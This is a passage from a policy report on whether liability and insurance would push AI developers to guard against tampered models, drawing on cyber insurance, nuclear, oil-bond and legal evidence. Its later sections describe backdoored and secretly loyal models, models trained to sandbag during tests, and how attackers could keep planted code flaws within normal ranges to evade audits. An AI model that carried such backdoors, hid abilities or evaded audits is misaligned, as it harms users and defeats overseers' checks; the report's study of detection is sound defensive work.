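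Even so, companies do spend more on security after an attack. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, compared job advertisements from companies that had and hadn't suffered breaches. After a breach, companies were about two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job, and they also advertised more jobs for lawyers and public relations staff. Together, the extra jobs in all three fields came to about $62,000 a year in wages for the average company, and the public relations jobs often came first. These figures reflect intended spending, since some of the jobs may not have been filled.

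The most recent study, *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026), compares the security products used by 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with those used by 102 others of similar size in the same industries. It sorts the products by the five functions in a federal framework, which range from identifying risks to recovering from an attack.

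| Average per organisation | Victims, 2018 | Victims, 2022 | Others, 2018 | Others, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions covered, out of five | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 |
| Core product types used, out of four | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| Security products in total | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 |

The victims broadened their defences significantly more than the others did, but the difference in the total number of products wasn't statistically significant. The database counts products and not what they cost. The way it classifies products also changed between 2018 and 2022, although that affected both groups. The study doesn't measure whether the victims suffered fewer attacks afterwards.

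An attack also differs from a rise in liability because it shows a company where its defences are weak and gives its security staff a strong argument for a larger budget. The company might have bought the same products even if nobody could sue it. A 2024 study by Faheem Shaikh and Mikko Siponen is somewhat more relevant. Hajizada and colleagues cite it as evidence that companies invest more in security after more expensive breaches, but legal costs are only part of what makes a breach expensive.

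Spending after an attack may also achieve less than spending before one. Hajizada and colleagues cite a health care study by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, which found that investments made in advance led to fewer breaches than those made in response to a failure. They also cite a 2025 study in which companies spent more intensively on IT after a breach but started fewer new IT projects. Liability would be most useful if the prospect of damages changed an AI developer's behaviour before the first serious compromise.

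### Patches and share prices

Research on software makers themselves mostly concerns publicity about security flaws. In 2010 Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang studied how quickly software makers released patches to correct such flaws. They used flaws recorded by CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and by the security website SecurityFocus. Once a flaw was public, the software's maker was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Makers also patched severe flaws faster.

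People don't choose at random which flaws to publish, so part of the difference may reflect the flaws themselves. Attackers also learn about a flaw when it is published, which makes a patch more urgent for customers. The study shows that pressure can speed up repairs, but a faster repair doesn't mean the company will write safer software next time. The company may even spend less on prevention if it can rely on quick patches, as in Lam's model of liability.

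For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be replacing a model quickly after someone published evidence of a backdoor. Replacement takes longer than most patches if the developer has to retrain the model.

In a 2007 study of about 150 announcements of flaws, Telang and Sunil Wattal looked for a financial reason for software makers to prevent them. They compared the change in each company's share price with the change expected from the wider market. The shares lost about 0.6% of their value on average when a flaw became public, and more when the flaw was severe or the company had no patch ready.

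A 0.6% fall would cost the shareholders of a $500 billion company $3 billion, which is more than most developers are likely to pay under their current contracts. But share prices move for many reasons, and some of the loss may be temporary. The flaws that Telang and Wattal studied had reached the news, while a well-hidden backdoor might never be reported. They did not measure whether the companies then spent more on security.

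Evidence from pollution suggests that a fall in its share price can change a company's behaviour. American companies have to report their releases of toxic chemicals. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, who found that the companies whose shares fell most after these disclosures later reduced their emissions the most. But pollution is easier to measure than security, so investors and managers could tell whether a company had improved.

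### Product liability and research

Manufacturing provides the best evidence on companies that pay damages for defective products. In a 1993 study of large American manufacturers in the 1980s, the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared companies' expected liability costs with their spending on research and development and their introduction of new products.

Liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15% at the average level of liability costs in the sample. The effect was stronger for research into products than for research into manufacturing processes. This difference fits the liability explanation, because courts at the time were increasingly holding companies responsible for unsafe designs. Where liability costs were very high, liability led companies to do less research and introduce fewer products.

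Viscusi and Moore compared companies with different liability costs rather than studying the effects of a sudden change in the law. Makers of dangerous products may face more lawsuits and also need more research. Much research and development has nothing to do with safety, and the study doesn't show whether injuries fell.

A 15% increase would raise the invented developer's integrity spending in the Gordon–Loeb example from $21.6 million to $24.8 million, still far below the best level of $90 million. But the manufacturers' figure covers all their research, and a company could greatly increase its safety research without adding 15% to the total. A developer with a $10 billion research budget could add the missing $68.4 million by raising that budget by less than 1%.

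## Has insurance made firms more secure?

Insurers have sold cover against hacking since the late 1990s, so there is more evidence about insurance than about software makers' liability. Most of it comes from ordinary companies insuring against data theft and ransomware, not tampering with AI models. It still helps answer two questions that matter for AI developers: whether insurers can tell careful customers from careless ones, and whether they can make the careless ones improve.

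### What governments hoped for in 2012

In 2001 Schneier predicted that every organisation would buy insurance for its network, and that discounts would persuade companies to replace insecure systems with safer ones. Governments took up the idea about a decade later. *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods, 2019) describes a workshop on cyber insurance at the US Department of Homeland Security and the roundtables that followed. The European Union's network security agency published a report on the subject in 2012.

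According to Woods and Moore in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, supporters of cyber insurance expected insurers to use the usual inspections, discounts and conditions of cover. They also expected insurers to provide expert help after an attack and learn from claims which precautions work. Officials writing reports on the subject relied largely on individual opinions, because hardly anyone had collected data on the market.

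### From audits to questionnaires

The first cyber insurers tried to make their clients more secure. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) reports that AIG gave a 25% discount to customers whose security passed an outside audit. The broker InsureTrust tested its clients' networks and told clients how to rebuild them. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on making their clients safer.

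The prices were mostly guesswork. An AIG executive recalled treating an attack that shut down a website like a fire, and called the resulting estimate "a complete guess". The business was still very profitable. AIG reportedly sold $100 million of cover with a loss ratio of 11%, which means claims took 11 cents of each premium dollar.

Profits attracted competitors, and by the 2010s many insurers had replaced audits with questionnaires. Companies bought from whichever insurer asked the fewest questions and required the fewest precautions. Woods and Wolff call this a race to the bottom. At first, insurers could still make money while knowing very little about their customers' security. In 2018 the median loss ratio for American cyber policies was 35%, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance generally.

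### How much security affected the price

American insurers often have to file their policies and prices with state regulators. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues used these filings to study how insurers set premiums. According to their abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017), many insurers charged a flat rate, others adjusted it for the customer's revenue and industry, and the more sophisticated ones also considered security measures.

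Woods and Moore report that 45% of the pricing formulas in the filings did not factor in security at all. In *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts security investments*, Woods and Simpson (2018) cite the same research team's earlier finding that only 33% of insurers considered security when setting prices. On either figure, a large share of the market gave customers no financial reason to improve their security.

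Where discounts existed, they were often small. Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market, who decide whom to insure and at what price. The underwriters gave discounts for a good overall impression, but couldn't say how much any single precaution was worth. One said that keeping good logs wouldn't earn a customer a 10% discount.

A discount of that size can easily be too small to make a precaution worth buying. The hypothetical developer that paid a $1.3 million premium needed a discount of about 15%, or $0.2 million, to justify buying a $0.5 million precaution. AIG's original 25% discount would have been enough, but 10% would not. Woods and Moore add that a discount for precautions a company already has doesn't encourage it to take new ones.

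Insurers also rarely made cover depend on keeping systems secure. In one exception, Columbia Casualty refused to pay Cottage Health System, which had overstated its security to the insurer. Brokers had little reason to accept such conditions for a customer. They usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they make more from a broad, expensive policy than from a cheap one with strict requirements.

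MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan reached a similar conclusion in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021), after a year-long project at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and the University of Kent. They interviewed people in government, insurance and other businesses, who consistently said that the security benefits of insurance had yet to fully materialise. Most insurers had used "neither carrots (financial incentives) nor sticks (security obligations)". However, the interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, just as insurers were starting to get stricter.

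### The ransomware losses

Insurers became stricter because of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money to release them. According to a report that MacColl and colleagues cite, the average ransom rose from $84,116 in late 2019 to $220,298 in early 2021. Small companies with little valuable data to steal also began to suffer expensive attacks. The loss ratios of five large insurers, which Woods and Wolff take from American regulators' reports, show the effect.

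| Insurer | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 36% | 101% | 131% | 48% |
| AXA | 57% | 98% | 87% | 66% |
| Chubb | 29% | 61% | 77% | 54% |
| CNA | 27% | 106% | 88% | 27% |
| Travelers | 23% | 86% | 73% | 35% |

Insurers raised their prices sharply. American cyber premiums more than doubled in two years, to $4.6 billion in 2021, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023). Some insurers also refused to cover companies unless they used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and software that detects intruders on individual computers.

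Higher prices alone would have improved the loss ratios in 2022, but claims seem to have fallen as well. Multiplying AIG's premiums by its loss ratio gives claims of roughly $315 million in 2021 and $142 million in 2022. By the same calculation, Chubb's claims fell from about $364 million to $325 million, even though it sold more cover.

Stricter requirements may explain part of the improvement, but Woods and Wolff suggest that the war in Ukraine may also have disrupted ransomware gangs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* attributes the earlier losses largely to the pandemic, when companies moved staff to remote work before they could secure it. If so, some of the improvement would have come without stricter requirements. Woods and Wolff place more of the blame on insurers, which had relied on questionnaires and failed to predict the surge in attacks. One insurer admitted that it had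 rewritten its ransomware rules from "my understanding and not from real data".

### What happened to the MFA requirement

MFA has since become almost universal among companies that apply for insurance. *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind* (Hinton, 2026) cites data from the broker Marsh in which 90% to 100% of applicants in almost every group say they have it. Insurers probably deserve some of the credit, although governments and software companies were recommending MFA at the same time.

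This success has made the question less useful, because an insurer can't distinguish between customers who all give the same answer. Hinton describes a manufacturer that required MFA on every account but allowed codes sent by text message. An attacker got past this protection, took over the chief financial officer's account and stole £150,000. The company could truthfully have told its insurer that it used MFA.

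An insurer that asked AI developers whether they audit their models for backdoors would soon have the same problem, because every developer would say yes, including one that had only asked a model a few hundred questions. The insurer would need to ask how many planted backdoors the audit catches.

Competition has also returned. American cyber insurance prices fell for an eighth consecutive quarter in early 2026, although the loss ratio had risen from 48.7% to 53% in 2025 (Hinton, 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*). Companies are unlikely to remove MFA just because insurance has become cheaper, but insurers will find it harder to demand new security measures while customers can easily switch to another insurer.

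### Advice, lawyers and missing reports

Insurers also offer customers training, security software and advice. In *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, a 2025 book based on interviews, observation and industry documents, Talesh concludes that these services are largely symbolic, reassuring customers and the public without making organisations much safer. Talesh also finds that regulators and rating agencies have come to defer to insurers' practices without evidence that these practices work. This kind of research is good at showing how insurers design and sell their services, but it can't measure how many attacks the services prevent.

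The help insurers provide after an attack has a better reputation. Insurers negotiate lower prices with investigators and can compare the investigators' work across many claims. Woods and Moore call these services the success story of cyber insurance, but in a study they cite, which covered 70 claims, the most common expense was lawyers.

Putting lawyers in charge of a breach investigation can prevent a company from learning what went wrong. In a 2023 article based on more than 60 interviews, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a full report or recommend improvements, for fear of lawsuits. The fear is realistic, since in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its data breach. But without a report, the company's own engineers may not know what to fix, and its insurer can't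 learn which precautions failed.

### Scanning and monitoring

Some newer insurers scan their customers' systems over the internet and warn them about weaknesses. Woods and Wolff cite one such insurer, which reported a 65% fall in ransomware claims between April and September 2020 after it warned customers about flaws that gangs were exploiting. The fall is encouraging because attacks were increasing generally, but the figure is the insurer's own, has no comparison group, and covers only six months.

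Car insurance provides better evidence on monitoring. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman's study of American drivers who let their insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, but those who did also became about 30% safer once the insurer was tracking them. The paper also cites a study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, which found strong evidence that car insurance in general makes drivers less careful. The difference fits the theory that insurance makes people more careful only when the insurer can observe their behavior.

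External scans would reveal little about model integrity. They can find a server a developer has left open to the internet, but not poisoned training data or an engineer who can change the weights without anyone else's involvement. Some cyber insurers now receive security data directly from their customers' cloud providers. An AI developer's insurer would need similar access to the records of who changed a dataset or a model.

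### Whether the required controls work

Requirements are useful only if the required precautions prevent attacks. This is hard to test because companies often buy protection after an attack, and attractive targets buy more of it. Companies with more precautions therefore tend to report more attacks in raw data.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to avoid this problem with a mandatory Israeli government survey from 2020 and 2021, which 81% of the 2,500 selected firms answered. They studied the 993 firms that knew about a cybersecurity directive from June 2017. They used full implementation of the directive as an instrumental variable, something that leads firms to adopt more precautions but otherwise has no effect on attacks. The directive came years before the attacks in the survey, so the attacks could not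 have prompted it.

The survey asked about 20 precautions, including six basic ones such as multi-factor authentication, strong passwords and prompt software updates. For large online firms, which faced the greatest risk, adopting all six basic precautions reduced the estimated chance of an incident within a year from 80% to 42%. For a similar group, using 18 of the 20 precautions instead of 13 reduced the estimated chance from 81% to 58%.

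These effects are surprisingly large. Firms that fully implemented the directive used only about one more precaution on average than the other firms (15.8 compared with 14.7), and 42% of them had an incident, compared with 49% of the others. If the firms that fully implemented it were also more careful in ways the survey didn't ask about, the method would overstate the effect of the listed precautions. The survey also counted failed attacks as incidents, and only about a tenth of the firms with incidents reported any harm.

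Even if the estimates are right, they don't show that insurance makes firms safer. The study used a government directive as its instrument and didn't examine what insurers required. An insurer that accepts only firms with multi-factor authentication may attract firms that already had it. The Israeli result shows that insurers could reduce attacks if they got more firms to adopt basic precautions, but not that insurers get firms to do so.

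### Insured and uninsured firms

*Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025) compares insured and uninsured firms using a Canadian national survey in which 18% of businesses reported a cyber security incident in 2021. After allowing for other differences between firms, those with cyber insurance were about 4 percentage points less likely to report one. The result is only weakly significant, and it may reflect insurers turning away risky applicants rather than improving their customers' security.

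Another approach is to ask companies why they spend money on security. *The Control Cyber Insurers Expect Is The One IT Teams Find Hardest* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 1,132 IT professionals by the software company Kaseya. Among clients of outside IT providers, compliance or insurance requirements prompted security spending as often as attacks did. Kaseya sells security products, and the survey combines insurers' demands with legal ones, so the effect of insurance alone could be much smaller.

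Comparing insured firms with uninsured ones will become harder as more companies buy cover. *Seventy Percent Now Buy Cyber* (Hinton, 2026) reports that, in a survey for the insurer Travelers, 82% of large American businesses that buy commercial insurance had a cyber policy in 2026, up from 73% a year earlier. The few that remain uninsured are probably unusual in other ways. An insurer could run a better test by introducing a new requirement for some customers earlier than for others, choosing the order at random.

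### Bonds for Texas oil producers

Texas came close to such an experiment with a law, passed in June 2001, that required every oil and gas producer to post a bond or equivalent security. Small producers had often caused environmental damage they couldn't pay for, and used bankruptcy to escape the bill. With a bond, a guarantor pays for the damage if the producer doesn't, and can then try to recover the money from the producer. This creates less moral hazard than ordinary insurance because the producer still owes the full amount.

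Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the rule's effects. The rule took effect in March 2002, but each producer had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months and producers couldn't change them, so Boomhower could compare the output of producers that already had to comply with that of similar producers that didn't yet.

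Boomhower's *Online Appendix* reports that many small producers left the industry. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 17% the year before. The rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Becoming subject to the rule also reduced output by about 5% among the smaller firms that remained.

| Outcome in Texas | Change after the reform |
|---|---|
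| Wells that departing firms abandoned without sealing, per lease | −65% |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | −25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas), per active rig | −69% |
| Blowouts, compared with the trend in Louisiana | −51% |

These environmental results come from comparing the years before and after the reform, which is weaker evidence than the comparison by licence month. The Louisiana comparison helps to rule out national causes, but its estimate is imprecise, consistent with a fall in blowouts of anywhere from about 5% to nearly 100%. Violations and blowouts also began falling when the law passed, before producers needed bonds. Producers may have been improving their records in advance, since guarantors charge more to those with bad records.

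The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that small producers accounted for the fall in violations, while large ones hardly changed. Violations fell partly because practices improved and partly because the worst offenders left the industry and their business went to larger, safer companies. An insurance mandate for AI developers might similarly drive out a careless start-up that couldn't get cover. It would do less to change a rich developer that could already pay for most of the harm it might cause.

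The rule also had drawbacks. Supporters of a bill to relax it said that many small producers couldn't find a bond at a reasonable price, according to a 2003 analysis by the Texas legislature's House Research Organization. Some of the producers that closed may have been careful.

Companies can also avoid responsibility for old wells by selling them. The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost of sealing a well at $20,000 to $180,000, and explains that a rich company can avoid it by selling to a financially weak one that may go bankrupt. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find that US wells that change hands are less likely to be sealed. An AI developer could similarly transfer an ageing model, with any undiscovered backdoors, to a company with few assets, so the insurance requirement would need to follow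 the model to its new owner.

### Nuclear insurers' estimates and inspections

Nuclear power is a closer comparison in some ways, because a single accident could be catastrophic and there have been very few accidents. Since 1957 American law has required nuclear operators to carry liability insurance. Insurers pooled their money to provide it, and the pool became American Nuclear Insurers.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a 1981 study that used premiums to infer how likely insurers thought a serious reactor accident was. The insurers' implied estimate was about one accident per 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government-commissioned estimate was one per 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate would mean an accident every four years, and the government-commissioned one an accident every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual events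 found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

Insurers may not have understood reactors better than the government's experts did. They usually charge extra when they are unsure about a risk, so a calculation based on premiums would make accidents look more likely. But that caution would still have been useful, because the official estimate of their likelihood was far too low.

The pool also inspects each plant and adds a surcharge if it finds problems. Its ratings tend to match government safety reports and an index kept by the industry's safety institute, so the inspectors appear able to tell safer plants from riskier ones. It is harder to establish whether the inspections make plants safer, because government inspectors visit the same plants and no comparable group of American plants operates without insurance.

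### Early workers' compensation

Most American states introduced workers' compensation between 1911 and 1920. Employers had to pay for workplace injuries even if they had not been negligent, and generally had to buy insurance or prove that they could pay. Because states changed their laws at different times, economists could compare accident rates before and after the change.

The effects of workers' compensation laws varied by industry. James Chelius found that deaths in machinery accidents fell after states adopted them, while Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose. A factory owner could put a guard on a machine fairly cheaply, but a mine owner couldn't easily supervise men working alone underground, and more generous compensation may have made the miners themselves less careful.

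Later evidence is more favourable. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore estimated that American workplace death rates in the 1980s would have been as much as a third higher without workers' compensation. By then, insurers based a large employer's premiums on that employer's accident record, so employers that prevented injuries paid less. Small employers paid rates based mainly on their industry, because a small company can go years without an accident by luck.

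### How frontier developers compare

Frontier developers have some features in common with each of these industries.

| | Cyber insurance | Texas bonds | Nuclear insurance | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholders | Millions of policies | Thousands of firms | Dozens of plants | A handful of companies |
| How insurers judge care | Questionnaires and scans | Past record and finances | Inspections | Inspections and test attacks, if developers allow them |
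| Competition between insurers | Strong | Some | One national pool | Depends on the law |
| Whether accidents are obvious | Usually | Usually | Yes | Often not, if tampering is well hidden |

There are two main reasons to think compulsory insurance for AI developers could work better than ordinary cyber insurance has. An insurer with only a few large customers could afford to inspect them regularly instead of relying on questionnaires. A single pool would also keep insurers from competing by loosening their security requirements, which weakened cyber insurance.

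But with so few developers, claims would give insurers very little evidence of which precautions work. Woods calculates that when fewer than 0.3% of companies have an incident each year, a trial would need more than 8,600 companies to show that a product halves the risk. Workers' compensation insurers can reward a large employer for having fewer injuries. But a developer with no known compromises may be careful, lucky or unaware of a backdoor, so its insurer would have to rely on tests with planted backdoors.

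The insurer would also learn more if developers defended themselves in different ways. Woods and Simpson simulated an insurer with four customers who faced the same 25 possible weaknesses. Sharing information about attacks could leave all four better off, but only if they used different defences, so that an attack on one revealed a weakness the others still had time to fix. The simulation assumes that the insurer can choose each customer's defences, which few real insurers can do. A compulsory pool might have that power, but if it required every developer to use the same backdoor audit, an attacker who learned to fool the audit could do so at every developer.

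## Would a compromised model be discovered and traced?

If an attacker can fool every developer's audits, liability also fails, because nobody can sue over unnoticed tampering. A developer pays damages only if someone notices the harm, sues in time, shows that tampering rather than an ordinary error caused it, and convinces a court that the developer is responsible. Insurance depends on the same steps, because premiums reflect expected claims.

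Suppose victims have a 50% chance of noticing the tampering. If they do, they have a 40% chance of proving that it caused their loss, then a 50% chance of establishing that the developer is responsible, and finally an 80% chance of having sued in time. The chance of a successful claim is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08

or 8%, although no single step looks hopeless. The table applies these invented figures to the Gordon–Loeb example, in which a compromise costs the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion.

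| Assumption | Chance of a successful claim | Integrity spending |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | $21.6 million |
| The four chances above | 8% | $31.5 million |
| Victims always notice, other chances unchanged | 16% | $39.4 million |
| A 90% chance at every step | 66% | $73.1 million |
| Every claim succeeds | 100% | $90 million |

Improving one step achieves little while the others remain weak. The developer's choices leave other people with $217 million of expected harm, but if only 8% of that harm leads to claims, an insurer would expect about $17 million of claims.

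The chance of discovering and tracing a compromise would vary greatly with the kind of attack. Users noticed within hours when Grok kept bringing up South Africa, but a secret loyalty might never be discovered. Liability would therefore mostly encourage developers to prevent the tampering that is easiest to find.

### How often investigators find planted behaviour

Researchers test detection by planting a behaviour in a model and asking other people or an AI system to find it. Results from 2025 and 2026 range from nearly 90% success to worse than guessing.

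The best detection results are for simple backdoors in small models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for a backdoor's trigger and needs no prior information about the trigger or its effect. It flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

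The scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same response. It did less well on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of the six models tested. It also needs the model's files, so a bank couldn't use it on a model the developer hosts.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish how often the scanner raises false alarms. The true rate could be as high as 20%. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models are compromised, and that a scanner catches 88% of those and flags 5% of the clean ones. It would flag about 9 compromised models and 50 clean ones, so a court that treated every flagged model as compromised would usually be wrong about them.

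Investigators do worse when the hidden behaviours are more varied. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts, and in 58% when the investigator had the best additional tool. Allowing ten guesses made success easier, and the experiment didn't measure false alarms because every model had a hidden behaviour. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and today's best models would probably do better.

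*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured false alarms. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to hide their abilities during tests. A second team spent up to 160 hours trying to identify those two. It judged only one model correctly, missing one of the two and wrongly accusing all three harmless models. With up to 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, it judged two correctly. Random guessing would typically get two or three right. Five models and one team of investigators can't establish a general success rate, but the false accusations show why a developer might dispute an auditor's findings.

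These experiments give mixed evidence on whether it helps to see inside a model. Banerjee and Aarne expect white-box methods to find backdoors that questioning misses, and white-box methods were more promising in the sandbagging exercise. In *AuditBench*, however, the most successful tools only questioned the model. White-box access may be more useful for monitoring a model in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment in which simple measurements of a model's internal activity distinguished moments when a backdoor was about to act from ordinary ones, with a score above 99%, where 50% would be chance. The researchers had planted those backdoors themselves.

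IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the longest research programme on the subject for several years from 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that statistical checks of a model's weights worked best on small models, and that searching for the trigger was more successful but needed much more computing power. They judge traditional methods obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible inputs. Microsoft's scanner suggests that this judgement is too pessimistic for simple backdoors.

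Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that a model develops by learning a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much like planted backdoors. A developer accused of letting someone tamper with its model could therefore argue that the weakness arose naturally.

### How SolarWinds and xz Utils came to light

The attack on SolarWinds shows how long tampering with ordinary software can go undetected. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, says that Russian spies may have entered the company's network as early as January 2019. According to iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*, they added hidden code to its Orion software in February 2020 and removed it from the company's systems that June. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020, ten months after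 the code was added.

The US Justice Department, a SolarWinds customer, saw a sign of the attack about six months before it was uncovered, according to a Wired investigation quoted in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023). In late May 2020, the department noticed one of its Orion servers contacting an unfamiliar system. It brought in Microsoft and the security firm Mandiant, and SolarWinds' engineers looked for a vulnerability, but nobody realised what had happened. Mandiant's parent company, FireEye, uncovered the attack that November, only after the spies had broken into its own network. An analyst had noticed that someone had registered a phone with no number to an employee's account.

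The attack on xz Utils, a free program for compressing files, took more than two years to prepare and about five weeks to discover. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful code in October 2021, later gained control of releases, and published a version with a backdoor on 24 February 2024. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor in late March while investigating slow logins. Freund reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Most versions of Linux had not yet adopted the compromised release.

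Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) credits the backdoor's discovery to luck and argues that similar operations have probably succeeded unnoticed. If so, the known cases make discovery look faster than it usually is.

In both cases, outsiders noticed a side effect of the malicious code, such as a strange connection or a delay of half a second. A poisoned model runs on the same software as a clean one and needn't cause either. Once investigators suspected xz Utils and Orion, they could read the malicious instructions, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way.

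### Proving that tampering caused the loss

If the developer announced that its coding model was compromised, and the bank from the earlier examples sued over a theft, the bank would have to show that tampering more likely than not caused its loss, which is the standard in most civil cases. This would be difficult in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, because the attackers keep the number of flaws within the normal range for AI-written code.

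Suppose the bank's software would have contained 100 exploitable flaws anyway, and tampering added 10. If the bank knows only that thieves used one of the 110, the chance that it was planted is about 9%. People suing over injuries they blame on drugs or chemicals have faced the same problem. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court required evidence that a drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

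The bank has a stronger case if it can show that the thieves knew where to find the planted flaws. If criminals exploit half of the planted flaws but only 2% of the ordinary ones, they use five planted flaws for every two ordinary ones, and the chance that the flaw used against the bank was planted rises to 71%. The bank would need evidence from many of the developer's customers to establish those rates.

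The bank can more easily prove the cost of rewriting the software. It only has to show that the compromised version of the model wrote its code, since nobody can tell which parts are safe.

| Record | What it could prove | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| History of the bank's code | Which parts the model wrote, and when | Bank |
| Server logs from the theft | Which flaw the thieves used | Bank or its cloud provider |
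| Record of which model version was running | That the compromised version wrote the code | Developer |
| Saved copy of the compromised model | That it plants flaws under certain conditions | Developer |
| Training data and its sources | How the poison got in | Developer and its data suppliers |
| Approvals and access logs | Who changed or released the model, and what tests came first | Developer |
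| Intelligence about the attackers | Who was responsible | Governments and security firms |

The developer holds most of the evidence the bank needs. American courts can order a defendant to hand over internal documents, but usually only after the claimant has alleged enough facts to make the claim plausible. A bank that merely suspects tampering may never meet that standard. A developer has to preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but until then it can generally delete old logs as a matter of routine.

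Records can also be missing by accident. GAO found that investigators could collect only limited evidence after the SolarWinds attack because federal agencies had kept different amounts of data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an internal setting at Anthropic disabled both a safety filter and its log. Anthropic could reconstruct what had happened because it still had the raw transcripts. It had a model read them, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk.

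Even complete records might not reveal where a behaviour came from. Banerjee and Aarne explain that training the same model twice doesn't give identical results, so an expert witness can't simply repeat the training run without the suspect data and compare the two models. They consider it an open problem whether investigators who already know the behaviour can reliably find the data that caused it.

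### When a criminal or a state did the damage

A developer that lost on these points would blame the attacker. In American courts that defence usually fails if the crime was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness, especially when the missing precaution was meant to prevent that kind of crime.

Two terrorism cases show how a developer's control over its model could affect its liability. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, its owner sued the makers of the fertiliser in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999 because the bombers had deliberately turned a safe product into a weapon. In 2003 a federal judge allowed victims of the September 11 attacks to sue the airlines, whose job included keeping hijackers off their planes. A developer that hosts its own model is more like the airlines, because it controls who can reach the weights, while one whose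 published model someone else later doctored is more like the fertiliser makers.

Hacking cases support the same conclusion. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), criminals stole the personal data of about 62,000 employees of a hospital group and used it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let the employees sue for negligence because the employer had collected the data and allegedly stored it without adequate protection. The court also let them claim purely financial losses, which courts in many other states would not allow.

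An attack by a foreign intelligence service is foreseeable too, and developers' own risk reports discuss the possibility. It is harder to establish whether better care would have stopped it. Suppose a precaution costs $0.5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an $80 million compromise from 2% to 1.2%. It prevents an average of $0.64 million of harm a year, so a careful developer would buy it. But it would have prevented only 40% of compromises, so no victim could show that its absence more likely than not caused the loss, and the developer could skip it every year without ever paying damages. Strict liability avoids this problem because the victim doesn't have to prove that a precaution would have prevented the loss.

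A court may also divide the blame between the developer and the attacker. In a separate case over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, a jury found the building's owner 68% responsible and the terrorists 32%, though New York's highest court later dismissed the claim because the owner was a public body. In states where each wrongdoer pays only its own share of the damages, victims of a foreign spy would have little hope of collecting the spy's share.

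### Time limits

In California, a victim has two years to sue over personal injury and three years over property damage. The period usually starts when the victim discovers the harm or has reason to suspect wrongdoing, so a backdoor hidden for five years wouldn't necessarily defeat the claim. New York generally allows three years for negligence, counted from the injury, so a bank there could lose its claim before learning it had been harmed.

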